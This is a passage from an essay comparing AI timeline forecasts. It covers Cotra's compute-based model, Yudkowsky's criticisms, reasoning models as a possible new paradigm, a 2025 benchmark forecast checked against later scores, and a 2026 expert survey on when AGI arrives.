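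Critics of this reading answer that reasoning models changed how much extra training compute improved a model. Each earlier GPT generation used roughly a hundred times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, yet most people considered it a comparable advance. A forecaster who looked only at training compute would have missed much of that progress. Yudkowsky warned about a similar failure, in which the quantity on the graph stops being the one that matters.

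Alexander's defenders reply that the gain can happen only once. Developers had used very little compute for reinforcement learning on language models, so they could multiply it quickly at first. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, its compute can grow only as fast as the budget does. Compute used in answering also costs money for every question, and beyond some point a person is cheaper. If this is right, progress should have started to slow by now. The index shows no slowdown so far. It gained about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

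On METR's measure, progress departed from the earlier trend, so reasoning models count as a new paradigm unless that trend was already changing. The Capabilities Index is a borderline case. The curves relating loss to training compute continued, but they accounted for less of the improvement. Alexander is right that nothing replaced deep learning or the transformer. His argument is weaker as a defence of scaling forecasts in general, because reasoning models shortened the time to reach a given ability and none of Cotra's inputs included them.

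### A forecast from just before the change

A forecast from February 2025 provides a small natural experiment. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted scores for early 2026, based mostly on models that predated reasoning training. They warned that this new method might make their forecasts too low.

They first fitted a straight line between a model's release date and its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve between that rating and the score on a benchmark. They tested the method by fitting the curves to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points when they started from the release date and 19.7 points when they started from training compute. The date probably did better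 because it also reflects improvements in method, which training compute does not measure.

Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that a model has to fix. One assumed that the model would have only simple tools, and the other that it would run inside the best software built around it. The choice matters because the same version of Claude fixed about 33 percent of the bugs with their simple tools and 62 percent in the best public system. For January 2026, they predicted 54 percent with simple tools and 87 percent for the best systems.

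In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models at the time, and reported a score of 80.9 percent. By then all the leading models were reasoning models. Pimpale and colleagues had feared that this change of method might push results above the old trend, but it didn't, since the score was a little below the higher forecast.

The benchmark may understate the acceleration, though. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 percent of the collection. At least 59.4 percent of those, or about 16 percent of all the problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84 percent. The best models were already at around 81, which left little room to show faster progress. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during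 training, which would raise their scores.

This is mild evidence that a trend fitted to dates can hold for a year despite a change of method. Pimpale and colleagues were much less sure about longer tasks. They expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, around December 2026, but their 95 percent range ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Whose forecast aged better

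In December 2025 Yudkowsky reopened his argument with Open Philanthropy. He wrote that Cotra's 2050 median had guided its grants and public position, and that most of the people there who disagreed with her expected even later dates. He considered his 2021 essay clearly vindicated.

Others thought the record was less one-sided. Yudkowsky had never published a median, but in 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he suggested that a child conceived then had a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. One participant took that remark to imply a median of about late 2028, and argued that if the real date is around 2040, Cotra's 2050 will have been just as close. Another pointed out that her forecast of billion-dollar training runs was far closer to the outcome than the superforecasters' forecast two years later.

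Yudkowsky replied that his main claim had been that nobody knew, and that he had called the dates too late only because people demanded a direction. That describes the essay fairly, but saying that nobody knows doesn't deserve much credit when the date turns out to be early.

Kokotajlo had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet years earlier, changed the inputs he disagreed with, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that people choose inputs to match what they already believe, since the same spreadsheet could give either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his beliefs. Both could be right, because Cotra's framework shows which inputs the date depends on but can't supply the compute requirement, the input on which Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed most.

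If present expectations are roughly correct, Yudkowsky now looks right that Cotra's date was too late. As Astral Codex Ten reconstructs his reasoning, either deep learning would succeed before the 2050s or researchers would have decades to find something better, and in both cases the date would be earlier than Cotra's. So far, the first seems to be happening. Cotra did better at predicting how progress would happen. Yudkowsky had suspected that GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, but developers got most of the progress since then by making similar networks larger and training them better.

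Closeness to today's expected dates is also a poor test of reasoning, because if AGI arrives in 2029, the closest forecasts will have come from a cruder method than Cotra's. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that in about 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, each predicted AGI in the late 2020s. They used the brain's operations per second, the same method that had led Moravec to predict 2010, though he had moved his date to 2040 by 1999.

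### Experts who still expect 2050

Alexander writes that expectations in 2026 range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that the later dates come mostly from people who think present methods will fail. That describes the people who follow these forecasts closely, but not the expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert on its panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures therefore imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent). In 2020, before ChatGPT and reasoning models existed, Cotra's model gave a 46 percent chance by 2050.

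Part of the explanation is the survey's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could transform the economy, or automate AI research as in Cotra's 2022 update, long before it met that standard. The panel members also have to agree that it has met the standard, which could take further years.

Another part may be the same caution that led the superforecasters to expect almost no growth in spending. The Forecasting Research Institute has written that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But AI has improved fastest on benchmarks, and a forecaster who expects AI to take much longer with work outside programming and mathematics can accept all of those results and keep a date near 2050.
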